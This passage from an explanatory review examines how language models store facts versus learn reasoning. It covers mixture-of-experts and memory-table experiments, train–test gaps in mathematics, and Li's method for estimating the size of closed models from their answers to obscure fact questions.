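| Llama 2 (dense) | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 | 25.0 |

In these results, models with more total parameters were not always more accurate. The mixture with 3.5 billion parameters did no better on TriviaQA than the 1.3-billion-parameter dense model it was based on. The mixture with 0.98 billion did far worse than a dense model with 0.72 billion. The model with the huge table has 20 times as many parameters as Llama 2 but scored lower on all three sets. However, Llama 2 had trained on twice as many tokens and used ten times as much computation.

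The mixtures may have done badly because of their routing. During training, each expert selected which tokens to process, but in testing each token went to its single best expert, a routing method the experts had not been trained with. Jelassi and colleagues routed each token to two experts in both stages. Their training data also included much more Wikipedia text than usual, as well as the benchmark questions. We can't tell from the two experiments which of these differences matters most.

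The huge table was probably far from full. At 2 bits per parameter it could hold more than 250 billion bits, many times the earlier estimates for Wikipedia and the textbooks together, and most facts in a trillion tokens of text will have had far fewer than 1,000 exposures. Adding the table to the 1.3-billion-parameter model nearly doubled the TriviaQA score but raised the HotpotQA score by less than half, as one would expect if a table helps more with single facts than with combining them.

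In a larger test, adding a 64-billion-parameter memory table to an 8-billion-parameter model raised its TriviaQA score by 5.9 points after 200 billion training tokens and by 4.5 points after a trillion. Berges and colleagues take the larger early gain as a sign that memory helps a model learn facts faster.

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of table, called Engram, in models closer to current practice. Engram looks up entries directly from the last two or three tokens, so a phrase such as "Princess of Wales" always leads to the same entries. A gate reduces the entries' effect when they don't fit the context. All four models had 3.8 billion active parameters and trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

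| | Dense | Experts | Fewer experts and a table | Fewer experts and a larger table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 4.1 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 39.5 |
| TriviaQA | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (includes many obscure subjects) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

Adding experts raised the TriviaQA score by nearly 16 points without increasing the active parameters. This supports the results of Jelassi and colleagues in a model more than ten times the size of their largest, and suggests that the mixtures in the earlier memory experiment were unusually weak. Since there was no dense model with 27 billion parameters, the comparison can't show whether experts store as much as dense layers of the same total size. The PopQA score rose by only 4 points, probably because extra capacity helps little with facts that the training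 text rarely mentions.

Replacing some experts with a table of the same size barely changed the fact scores, as expected if those scores depend mainly on total parameters. Surprisingly, it helped more with reasoning. Cheng and colleagues explain that an ordinary model uses several early layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person. A model with a table can look up such phrases and use those layers for other processing. When they compared internal vectors, the fifth layer of the model with a table most resembled about the twelfth layer of the model without one. Storing fixed associations can therefore improve reasoning indirectly, so the contrast between facts and reasoning is less sharp than the shortest-path task suggests.

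Other recent work on memory tables provides less evidence about facts. Li, Sigal and Liao (2026), in *MoME*, make the entry a word retrieves depend on context, so that "python" can retrieve different entries for the language and the animal. They mainly report better text prediction and a higher average on 22 general tests. Tibrewal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Chapters*, found that a small model with a memory lost less accuracy on science questions during fine-tuning than one without. But they tested no closed-book fact questions, and several of their scores are close to chance.

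*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) comes closer to the original design, using Wikipedia as its text and testing on four of the same five question sets, all except ComplexWebQuestions. However, one of its memories stores questions and answers from the benchmarks' training sets. Using only such stored pairs, the copying program that Lewis and colleagues tried scored 28.9 per cent on TriviaQA, including 81.5 per cent on repeated questions and zero on questions whose answers never occurred in training. Any gain from such a memory needs the same split by overlap before it can count as knowledge learned from Wikipedia.

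## The gap between training and test problems in mathematics

Near-copies of test questions in the training data made the fact scores harder to interpret. In mathematics, Jelassi and colleagues deliberately tested models on problems they had seen. They trained a second set of dense models and mixtures of experts on mathematical text, then compared their accuracy on problems from that text with their accuracy on official test problems. The difference, called the generalisation gap, was larger for the mixtures. This may mean that the mixtures rely more on remembered problems, but a gap can also grow because the training problems are easier or because a model is worse at solving new ones.

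### What the models learned from

The models had the same designs as those in the fact experiment, and each trained on about 66 billion tokens. Part of this text was *OpenMathInstruct-1* (Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues, 2024), a collection of machine-written solutions to the training problems of GSM8K and MATH.

| Source | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 29 |
| Mathematical web pages | 15 |
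| Mathematical code | 11 |
| DeepMind's generated exercises | 7 |
| OpenMathInstruct-1, correct solutions only | 2 |
| Six other sets of questions and solutions | 2 |

Two of the six other sets, MetaMathQA and NuminaMath-CoT, went in three times each.

Jelassi and colleagues averaged accuracy over five tests. Two use the MATH problems, and two use the GSM8K problems, one with the original numbers and the other with larger ones. The fifth, SVAMP, has simpler word problems. The mixtures scored lower than dense models with the same total number of parameters, and widening a model helped more than adding experts. As in the common-sense tests, the dense models also used much more training computation, so the experts themselves may not be the cause of the lower scores.

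The researchers drew the 1,319 GSM8K-like and 5,000 MATH-like training problems at random from OpenMathInstruct-1. Above 159 million parameters, mixture-of-experts models had a larger gap than dense models of the same total size on both sets. The paper plots the gaps without stating their sizes, so its claim is only that the gap is larger, not by how much. The smallest models probably solved too few problems of either kind for a gap to appear.

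### One pass, more than a hundred exposures

A single pass over the training data usually limits memorisation, but OpenMathInstruct-1 contains the same problems many times. Toshniwal and colleagues had Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model, write hundreds of solutions to each problem and kept those that reached the right answer.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 7,473 | 7,500 |
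| Solutions sampled for each problem | 256 | 896 |
| Problems with at least one correct solution | 7,469 | 6,978 |
| Different correct solutions kept | 1.04 million | 787,000 |
| Average for each solved problem | 139 | 113 |

One pass through the dataset therefore exposes a model to a typical problem more than 100 times, with the same question and answer but a differently written solution each time. In the biography experiments, repetition with varied wording worked very well for teaching facts. MetaMathQA adds further exposures because it consists of altered problems from existing training sets.

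The number of passes is also slightly uncertain. Nakamura and colleagues, who used the same dataset, report its size as 340 million tokens rather than 2 billion. Different ways of splitting text into tokens are unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. The larger figure may include the 6.6 million incorrect solutions that Toshniwal and colleagues also released, or it may reflect repeated copies. If it reflects copies, each problem had several hundred exposures.

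Memorising the answers would take very little space. If each final answer is one of about a thousand plausible numbers, storing it takes about 10 bits, and storing all 14,447 takes about 145,000. At 1 bit per parameter, a model with 159 million parameters could store about a thousand times that much, so a lack of space can't explain why dense models had smaller gaps than mixture-of-experts models.

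The form of the solutions may encourage recall. More than four fifths of them contain one short Python program followed by its output. A tested model that cannot run code has to predict that output, and for a training problem it has already seen the right output many times. A few solutions also reach the right answer by bad reasoning. For one problem about the ratio of two squares' perimeters, Mixtral listed five possible ratios and chose the one closest to the ratio of the areas, which happened to be correct. A model that imitates this will do well on that problem but badly on similar new ones.

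### Whether the training problems were easier

The official training problems in GSM8K and MATH don't seem to be easier than the test problems for a model that has seen neither. Toshniwal and colleagues held back 1,000 training problems from each benchmark while tuning their method. One of their 7-billion-parameter models solved 81.0 per cent of the held-back GSM8K problems and 41.6 per cent of the MATH ones. A later version, trained on about twice as much data, scored 80.2 per cent on the official GSM8K test and 44.5 per cent on the MATH test.

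However, OpenMathInstruct-1 leaves out problems that Mixtral never solved. This hardly matters for GSM8K, where only four are missing, but 522 are missing from MATH, or 7 per cent. Suppose a model can solve 30 per cent of all the MATH training problems but none of these 522. It will solve 32 per cent of the rest, so leaving them out creates a gap of about 2 points.

The sampling method could matter much more. Jelassi and colleagues write that they selected random problems. If they gave every problem an equal chance, the 2 points are the main concern. But each row of the dataset holds one solution, so choosing rows at random would favour easy problems, which have far more correct solutions. In the MATH part, the 1,324 problems with ten solutions or fewer make up 19 per cent of the problems but less than 2 per cent of the rows. The 233 problems with more than 448 solutions each make up 3 per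 cent of the problems but at least 13 per cent of the rows.

MATH problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5, and a model that Toshniwal and colleagues analysed solved 72.4 per cent of level 1 problems but only 16.3 per cent of level 5 problems. It would score 44.4 per cent on a hypothetical test with equal numbers of each. On a training sample with 70 per cent level 1 problems and 30 per cent level 5 problems, it would score 55.6 per cent without remembering any of them, so difficulty alone would produce a gap of about 11 points. Difficulty is less likely to explain the GSM8K gap, because Mixtral solved nearly all of those problems and its correct solutions are spread more evenly among them.

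### Comparing two gaps

Easier training problems raise both models' gaps, so the difference between the gaps is better evidence about memory than either gap alone. The effect of difficulty cancels only approximately, because easier problems don't help every model equally. Suppose 60 per cent of the training problems are easy but only 40 per cent of the test problems are. A dense model that solves half of the easy problems and a tenth of the hard ones scores 34 per cent in training and 26 per cent on the test, a gap of 8 points. A weaker mixture that solves 40 per cent of the easy problems and 8 per cent of the hard ones has a smaller gap of 6.4 points. The dense models were also stronger in the real experiment, so unequal difficulty probably made the reported difference smaller, if it had any effect.

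Memorisation does not cancel out when a mixture-of-experts model is compared with a dense model. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) trained several models on about 14 passes through the same Wikipedia text and argues that any memorisation "affects all variants equally". But the loss on held-out text exceeded the training loss by 0.13 and 0.15 for two mixtures, and by only 0.02 for a dense model. The argument may still hold for comparing one mixture with another. The loss figures point in the same direction as the mathematics gaps, but they can't isolate the effect of experts because the dense model had 93 times as many active parameters.

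### How much could be chance

A test set is a sample of possible problems, so a gap has a margin of error even if nothing is wrong with the design. For accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ problems, the usual 95 per cent margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

A hypothetical model that solves 40 per cent of 1,319 training problems and 30 per cent of 1,319 test problems has a gap of 10 points, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. With 5,000 problems in each set, the margin falls to 1.9 points.

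Comparing two models is harder. Suppose a second model solves 35 per cent of the training problems and 30 per cent of the test problems, a gap of 5 points. If the errors in the two models' gaps were independent, the difference between the gaps would be 5 points, with a margin of error of 5.1 points, and could easily be due to chance. But both models answer the same problems, and a problem that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If this gives their results a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to about 3.6 points and the difference is clear. A proper calculation compares the two models problem by problem.

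The formula assumes that every problem is different. If Jelassi and colleagues drew rows at random, 5,000 rows would cover at most about 3,600 different MATH problems on average, and the margin would be wider. The formula also ignores chance variation between training runs, which moved benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points in Allen-Zhu's experiments. A single pair of models would therefore be weak evidence, but a larger gap for mixtures at several sizes and on two benchmarks is harder to attribute to chance.

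### A larger gap without more recall

Even a real difference doesn't prove that mixtures remember more problems. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share r of its training problems, and solves a share s of all other problems by some method. Its training accuracy is r + (1 − r) × s and its test accuracy is s, so

generalisation gap = r × (1 − s)

A dense model and a mixture-of-experts model could each recall 20 per cent of their training problems, while the dense model solves 40 per cent of new problems and the mixture-of-experts model solves 20 per cent.

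| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 52% | 40% | 12 points |
| Mixture | 36% | 20% | 16 points |

The mixture-of-experts model has a larger gap in accuracy between training and test problems than the dense model, although both have memorised the same amount. Recall raises the dense model's accuracy on training problems less because that model could have solved many of the memorised problems anyway.

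Jelassi and colleagues suggest that memorisation may be harming the mixtures' reasoning. By this formula, weaker reasoning could explain some of the difference in gaps. But the effect is small when both models are poor at mathematics. If one solves 10 per cent of new problems and the other 5 per cent, their gaps differ by a factor of less than 1.06 when recall is equal. Dividing each gap by 1 − s would give a better estimate of recall and requires only the test accuracies, but it still assumes that models recall hard problems as often as easy ones.

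### Adding experts until mathematics gets worse

Nakamura and colleagues compared mixture-of-experts models with one another, not with dense models, adding experts while keeping the width and the number of active experts fixed. Their main models had 16 layers with 8 to 256 experts in each, and sent each token to between 2 and 16 of them. All the models trained on the same 125 billion tokens: 43 billion from the web, 32 billion of mathematics, 49 billion of scientific and reference text, and about 1 billion related to code.

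As the number of experts increased, the loss fell on both training and validation text, and accuracy on TriviaQA and HellaSwag rose steadily. But on GSM8K and GSM-Plus, which has eight altered versions of each GSM8K problem, the models' loss on the correct answers fell at first and then rose. Past a certain point, accuracy on GSM8K also fell. A developer who looked only at the validation loss would have kept adding experts.

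The turning point depended on the number of active parameters. Extra experts helped with both mathematics and facts in models with few active parameters, but models with more active parameters did better at mathematics with a smaller set of experts. When two models had the same training loss, the one that used more experts per token tended to solve more problems, so computation per token seems to matter separately from how well a model predicts text.

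Nakamura and colleagues also express the result in tokens per parameter, the number of training tokens divided by the number of total parameters. Accuracy on the mathematics tests was highest at around 20 tokens per parameter, which is about 6 billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. Scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag kept improving as models got larger and the ratio fell.

They then tried to reverse the decline by training the models further on GSM8K's training problems with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. Accuracy rose, but models with too many experts still did worse than those near the peak. Training on problems from MATH instead gave the same pattern. Sampling 128 solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer also raised accuracy without removing the decline. With more samples, the decline gradually eased in models that used eight experts per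 token but grew in those that used two. Using more experts per token at test time than in training brought no lasting gain.

In a separate experiment, models trained mostly on Python code, with four passes over it, also showed this reversal on two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Models with 32 layers behaved much like those with 16.

### Memorised problems or too little data

Overfitting is an obvious possible explanation, because the 125 billion training tokens included GSM8K's training problems and billions of tokens of text derived from them. Larger models might have memorised those problems instead of learning a general method. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by removing the main GSM8K-related datasets and training again. Scores were lower, but adding experts had the same effect on GSM8K performance, whether the models had one attempt per problem or many. Nakamura and colleagues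 do not explain some differences that appeared after reinforcement learning. The reduced mixture still contained about 52 million tokens from MetaMath, but that is very little compared with what they removed.

The falling validation loss is limited evidence against overfitting. If the validation text is a random sample of the same sources, it can contain new solutions to problems the model has already seen, and remembering a problem would lower the loss on these too. Testing the same models on their training problems would check this directly. If memorisation caused the fall in accuracy on new problems, accuracy on the training problems should keep rising during that fall.

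Nakamura and colleagues prefer the explanation that reasoning needs more data per parameter. If a layer has 8 experts and uses 2 for each token, each expert processes about 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens. With 256 experts, each processes about 1 billion, including perhaps 250 million tokens of mathematics. An expert can store a fact from the few passages that contain it, but may need many more examples to learn a method that works on any problem.

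This explanation fits the results, but the main experiments can't establish it. Every model in them was trained on the same number of tokens, so they can't distinguish an optimum of 20 tokens per parameter from an optimum of 6 billion parameters. Separating the two requires varying the amount of data, which was done for one model with 16 experts per layer.

| Test | 125 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
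|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9% | 53.5% |
| HellaSwag | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 31.8% | 36.3% |
| GSM-Plus | 18.8% | 21.4% |

The extra text was mostly ordinary web pages. By the paper's own token counts, total data increased eightfold while mathematics only roughly doubled, which may be why GSM8K scores improved so little. The model has about 7 billion parameters by a rough count, so its ratio rose from about 18 tokens per parameter to more than 140, and its mathematics still improved slightly. The figure of 20 therefore seems specific to this budget and data mixture. The number of *mathematics* tokens per parameter could be what matters. A better test would be to train models with 16 and 256 experts on several amounts of mathematics and see whether the peak moves. Nakamura and colleagues expect that with more data, models with more experts could perform better at reasoning too.

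Theory offers little help in choosing between the explanations. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) proves an upper bound on a mixture's error after training on n examples, which has the form

error ≲ (active parameters)^(−2β/d) + active parameters / n + routing term / n

Here β describes how smooth the target function is, and d is the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary. The bound does not include the total number of parameters, and the number of experts enters only through the routing term, which grows with its logarithm. Going from 8 to 256 experts, with two active, multiplies that term by about 2.5. According to the bound, adding experts should do little harm through overfitting or lack of data, but it should not help either. In practice, adding experts lowers the loss substantially, so the bound probably misses much of what experts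 do in a language model.

Newer results suggest that the decline is avoidable. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, report that adding experts at a fixed active size improved reasoning scores, including GSM8K, at all three model sizes they tried. They also trained a looped mixture of experts at the trillion-token scale. With 1.3 billion total parameters, it matched the reasoning scores of an ordinary mixture with 2.9 billion when both used the same training computation. These models were trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter, so the data explanation would predict no decline. The looped model's results also support the idea that more computation per token helps reasoning.

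Too little mathematical data per parameter is therefore a better explanation of the decline than memorised GSM8K problems, though the evidence is indirect. This shortage probably does not explain why the mixtures in the gap experiment did worse than dense models. The largest mixture had about 2.1 billion parameters and 66 billion tokens, or roughly 30 tokens per parameter, which is above the ratio at the peak. The mixtures more likely did worse because they had less width and computation for each token.

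### Increasing memorisation on purpose

If memorisation harms reasoning, forcing a model to memorise more should lower its accuracy on new problems. Zhang and Emami (2026) tried something close to this in *Memory Dial*. For each of five multiple-choice tests, they repeated 50 randomly chosen questions and their answers many times in the training text and kept 950 others out. Because the seen and unseen questions were chosen at random from the same source, neither set should be easier on average. The mathematics experiment could have used the same design by withholding some problems from OpenMathInstruct-1.

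They then trained the same model with different amounts of pressure to memorise, set by a number α between 0 and 1:

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss multiplies a model's scores for all tokens by ten before converting them to probabilities. This makes a wrong token's small lead over the right one ten times as large, so training pushes the model towards near-certainty about the exact text it has read. The loss applies to all the training text, but repeated passages are reinforced more often.

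Accuracy on seen questions rose with α in all 30 combinations of six models and five tests. The fitted increase from α = 0 to α = 1 ranged from 3 to 38 points and was generally greater in larger models, averaging about 21 points in the largest and 10 in the smallest. Accuracy on unseen questions changed by at most 0.7 points. The gap in this experiment therefore widened because of better recall rather than worse performance on new questions.

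The exact figures may be unreliable. Two tables give different accuracies for GPT-2 Small on unseen science questions without extra pressure, 45.8 and 63.2 per cent. As a separate comparison, Zhang and Emami also trained this model with only the sharpened loss, which is equivalent to α = 1. It answered 67.4 per cent of the seen science questions correctly, less than the 73.2 per cent they report at α = 0.6, which conflicts with a steady rise up to α = 1. They also found that the difference in perplexity between unseen and seen text shrank from 5.70 to 0.58 as α increased, and they treat this as a sign of stronger memorisation. Better recall of seen text would normally make that difference larger.

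None of the five tests involves mathematics, and 50 questions are few enough for a model to memorise without losing much else. Still, the main pattern agrees with the arithmetic experiment by Du and colleagues, in which attaching wrong answers to some sums hardly reduced accuracy on new ones. They offer a reason from their other task, about the crush of Adam's mentor. When they traced which network connections mattered for each ability, those behind correct answers to new questions appeared to be a subset of those behind the memorised wrong ones. A model that memorises in this way keeps its method for answering new questions and adds recall to it.

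## Estimating what released models know from fact questions

Outsiders don't control how developers train released models, and often don't know the training text or the number of parameters, but they can ask the models questions. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues used a set of fact triples called LAMA to show that models such as BERT could serve as stores of facts. A year later, Roberts and colleagues showed that larger models store more facts. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this finding to estimate a model's size. If size determines how many facts a model knows, its answers to fact questions should roughly indicate its number of parameters, even when the developer keeps that number secret.

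### Seven levels of obscurity

Li needed questions that a model could answer from memory but could not work out. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the 1,400 questions, but about 82 per cent of its suggestions were easy, whatever difficulty Li asked for. Li took most of the harder questions from outside records, because a model can hardly write reliable questions about facts it doesn't know. These records supplied 557 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 about computer scientists. For full credit on a scientist, the model has to name the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. It gets half credit for the field alone, since it could guess that.

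Li used six "landmark" models to sort questions into tiers by obscurity. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's landmark answers it correctly and the next smaller landmark does not. Li discarded questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong.

| Tier | Landmark model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Composer of the Enigma Variations |
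| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Year of the Battle of Hastings |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
| 7 | None | Country where Tadekho Hill is |

The sorting is noisy. For example, 64 per cent of all the models tested correctly answered one question in the hardest tier, which no landmark model had answered.

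### From accuracy to parameters

Li tested 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line to their scores:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 points. To estimate an unknown size, Li solves the equation for the number of parameters. For example, a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters scored 47.0 per cent, which gives an estimate of 27 billion.

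The line accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91). When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of two. Some were far off, such as about 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron, which has 70 billion, and about 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Five extra points of accuracy double the estimate, so errors grow quickly, because the size scale is logarithmic.

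Part of the regularity comes from how Li chose the questions. A landmark model should answer nearly every question in its own tier and the easier tiers, so the smallest landmark should score about one seventh, or 14 per cent, and the trillion-parameter one about five sevenths, or 71 per cent. The fitted line gives 19 and 72 per cent at those sizes, so its slope largely follows from the choice of questions. The more informative result is that dozens of other models, from many developers, fall close to the same line. Li also checked that the fit holds up when each landmark is left out, but the landmarks still influenced which questions were chosen.

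The table shows some of the size estimates for closed models in mid-2026, each with a range that should contain the true size nine times out of ten.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Estimate (trillions) | Range (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 83.4 | 5.3 | 1.7–17.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5 | 3.5 | 1.1–11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 3.0 | 0.9–9.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2 | 2.2 | 0.7–6.9 |
| Grok-4 | 76.6 | 2.0 | 0.6–6.3 |
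| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 0.2 | 0.1–0.8 |

The larger estimates are less certain than these ranges suggest. The two biggest open models in the fit have about 1 and 1.6 trillion parameters, so any estimate above 1.6 trillion is an extrapolation. Scores above 71 per cent also depend mostly on tier 6, which Li defined by what Gemini 3.1 Pro knows, and that model's size is unknown outside Google.

According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, Musk said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies 3 trillion for each of those two. Li's estimates of 2.1 and 2.0 trillion are about a third lower, but the stated size is well within Li's range. This is only mild support for the estimates, because a range from 0.6 to 6.3 trillion would have included almost any plausible size.

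### The price of a wrong answer

The first version of Li's study estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) corrected two faults and got 1.5 trillion. First, Li's study took off a point for each wrong answer but replaced negative tier scores with zero, contrary to the paper's description. Small models guess a lot, so this raised their scores and flattened the line relating score to model size, which made the same high score correspond to a much larger model. Second, about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, mostly because several researchers or places shared a name.

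Li accepted the criticism, explained that AI agents had produced the study in about four days, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops 89 questions and scores both wrong answers and refusals as zero. The estimates remain sensitive to such choices. In Li's comparison, scoring rules that fit the open models about equally well give estimates for GPT-5.5 from 2.2 to 4.9 trillion parameters. Scoring the first version's data without a penalty gave 7.6 trillion.

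No scoring rule is neutral between guessing and abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points. A guess with probability p of being right is worth, on average,

p − c × (1 − p)

Guessing raises the expected score when p, the probability that the guess is right, is greater than c / (1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is a full point, the guess must be more likely right than wrong. With no penalty, any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score, so a model that declines to answer when unsure will score lower on average than one that stores the same facts but guesses.

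Developers differ widely in how they train models to respond to questions the models can't answer correctly. When GPT-4.1 failed to answer a question in the three hardest tiers correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than refusing 98 to 99 per cent of the time. Claude models did so 11 per cent of the time on average. With no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-4.1's estimated size is 2.2 trillion parameters, about four times the 0.54 trillion estimated for Claude Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, both estimates are 1.2 trillion.

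Refusals can also make a newer model appear smaller than its predecessor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 per cent and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1 per cent. By Li's formula, Sonnet 4 would be less than a twentieth of the size. But it refused 85 per cent of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15 per cent for the older model. Li reasonably treats estimates for cautious models as lower bounds, but concedes that nobody has shown that Sonnet 4 still stores the answers to the questions it refuses.

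Some models also store facts that they fail to supply when they answer immediately. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it reasoned before answering, equivalent to a twelvefold increase in size under the formula. Across 30 comparisons with and without reasoning, this was the largest gain, and the average was 2.3 points. Some models scored lower with reasoning, perhaps because they refused more often.

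Guesses raise scores too, especially when there are few plausible answers. A model whose training data never mentioned Tadekho Hill is much more likely to guess its country correctly than to guess the founding year of an obscure museum. The best models answer 22 to 28 per cent of the tier 7 questions correctly, and Li attributes part of this to luck.

The same problem affects SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, when a developer reports only the percentage correct. SimpleQA is still a better guide to model size than most general tests. Among ten open models with published scores, size accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in SimpleQA, while among 30 models it accounted for only 52 per cent in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. At a given size, GPQA scores rose by about 2 points a month as newer models came out, while SimpleQA scores rose by 0.03 points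 a month.

### Models of the same size with different training

The method also assumes that models of the same size have had similar training. Li's best evidence for this comes from 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, accuracy on Li's questions rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. The rise would have been 1.29 points a month if models' efficiency at storing facts had improved as fast as an influential estimate says their efficiency in general ability has. Sturb and LawrenceC challenged this result in several ways, such as comparing models only with others from the same developer, and still found it. Changes in training text and training length therefore seem to have made little difference on average, unless more frequent refusals hid an improvement.

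An individual model can still be far from the average. Allen-Zhu and Li found that extra exposures let a model store more, so training a model for longer, or on more encyclopedic text, could make it look larger. The method would also have badly underestimated the size of the model that Berges and colleagues built with a huge memory table, which scored below the much smaller Llama 2. Li now describes the results as "effective knowledge capacity", meaning the size of a typical open model that knows as much. The results support that description better than they support a parameter count.

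Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in accuracy and active parameters for 41 per cent. This agrees with the controlled experiments, but Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range reduces how much variation active parameters can account for. In the first version of the study, the typical error in predicted size was only about 13 per cent greater with active parameters than with total ones.

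The mixture-of-experts models also scored 2 to 4 points higher on the fact questions than dense models with the same total number of parameters. In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, however, mixtures stored somewhat less knowledge per parameter than dense models. The released mixtures may have had more or better training, which this comparison does not control for.

Li also found that a subject's fame helped less than one might expect. For subjects with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, models gave the right name 73 per cent of the time but the right founding year only 47 per cent. Models knew the founding years of journals more often than the journals' prominence would suggest, and those of towns much less often. A town's founding year may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia article, while most other pages about the town discuss its weather, sport or transport.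 Whether a model knows a fact seems to depend on how often the training text states that particular fact, which Li could not count for closed models.

### Predicting accuracy from the training text

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could search the training text of the models they studied in *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (later retitled *Beyond Scaling*). They trained models with 1.6, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens of ordinary text and code, and added TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on a subset of the same data. They searched 2.3 billion paragraphs for 12,468 facts, each with a subject and an object, such as Apple and Cupertino for the location of a company's headquarters.

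Their prediction starts from three proportions: the share of paragraphs that mention the subject, P(s), the share that mention the object, P(o), and the share that mention both, P(s,o). These give

I = P(s,o) × log [P(s,o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

The logarithm is larger for pairs that occur together more often than chance would suggest. Suppose two companies each appear alongside their home city in one paragraph in a million, and each city appears in one in 100,000. If the first company's name appears in one paragraph in 1,000 and the second's in one in 100,000, the second pair has twice the I value. Jiang and colleagues argue that a model recalls Nvidia's headquarters more easily than Apple's because "Apple" appears in so many other contexts.

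They take the logarithm of I, rescale it to between 0 and 1 to get a value called MI, and adjust it for a model with Φ billion parameters:

SMI = MI^(1 + 1/Φ)

The researchers measured accuracy by wording a question about each fact in 20 ways and asking each version 20 times. SMI accounted for 84 to 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy in each of the four models, compared with 68 to 75 per cent for a simple count of joint appearances.

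These figures describe groups of facts, because Jiang and colleagues grouped facts with similar values and averaged each group's accuracy before fitting the line. Predictions for single facts are much less accurate, with a mean squared error of about 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of 21 to 24 percentage points. This may be partly because the formula counts names rather than statements. A paragraph can mention Apple and Cupertino without including the fact that the company has its headquarters there.

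The adjustment for size is also hard to extend to larger models. A fact with an MI of 0.5 has an SMI of 0.25 in a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.47 in one with 13 billion, and its SMI cannot exceed 0.5 at any model size. But Li's open models kept gaining accuracy past a trillion parameters. Even in the 13-billion-parameter model, adding size to the formula improved R² only from 0.840 to 0.844. The formula is therefore more useful for choosing which facts to include more often in the training text than for predicting what a much larger model will know.

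### Why trivia depends on phrases in the training text

Jiang and colleagues looked only at facts. To compare facts with mathematics, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, traced the answers of Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, back to their training text, a public collection called the Pile. Their method works as follows:

1. Pair short phrases from a test's questions with phrases from its answers, and keep the pairs that a separate model rates as similar in meaning.
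2. Count the documents in the Pile that contain both phrases, and divide by the number of times the question phrase appears. This estimates how strongly the training text links the two.
3. Check whether Pythia gives higher probabilities to the answer phrases with stronger links.

The two phrases may be far apart in a document, so the method can detect a fact even when no training sentence resembles the question. Wang and colleagues call a strong correlation "distributional memorization", a much looser standard than word-for-word memorisation.

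On TriviaQA, the rank correlation exceeded 0.35 with short phrases and grew with model size. On GSM8K, there was no significant correlation for Pythia or OLMo, another open family. The questions themselves explain much of the difference. The answer to a trivia question is usually a name that often appears in documents about its subject. The answer to Betty's wallet problem is 5, and knowing how many documents mention both wallets and the number 5 does not help to solve it.

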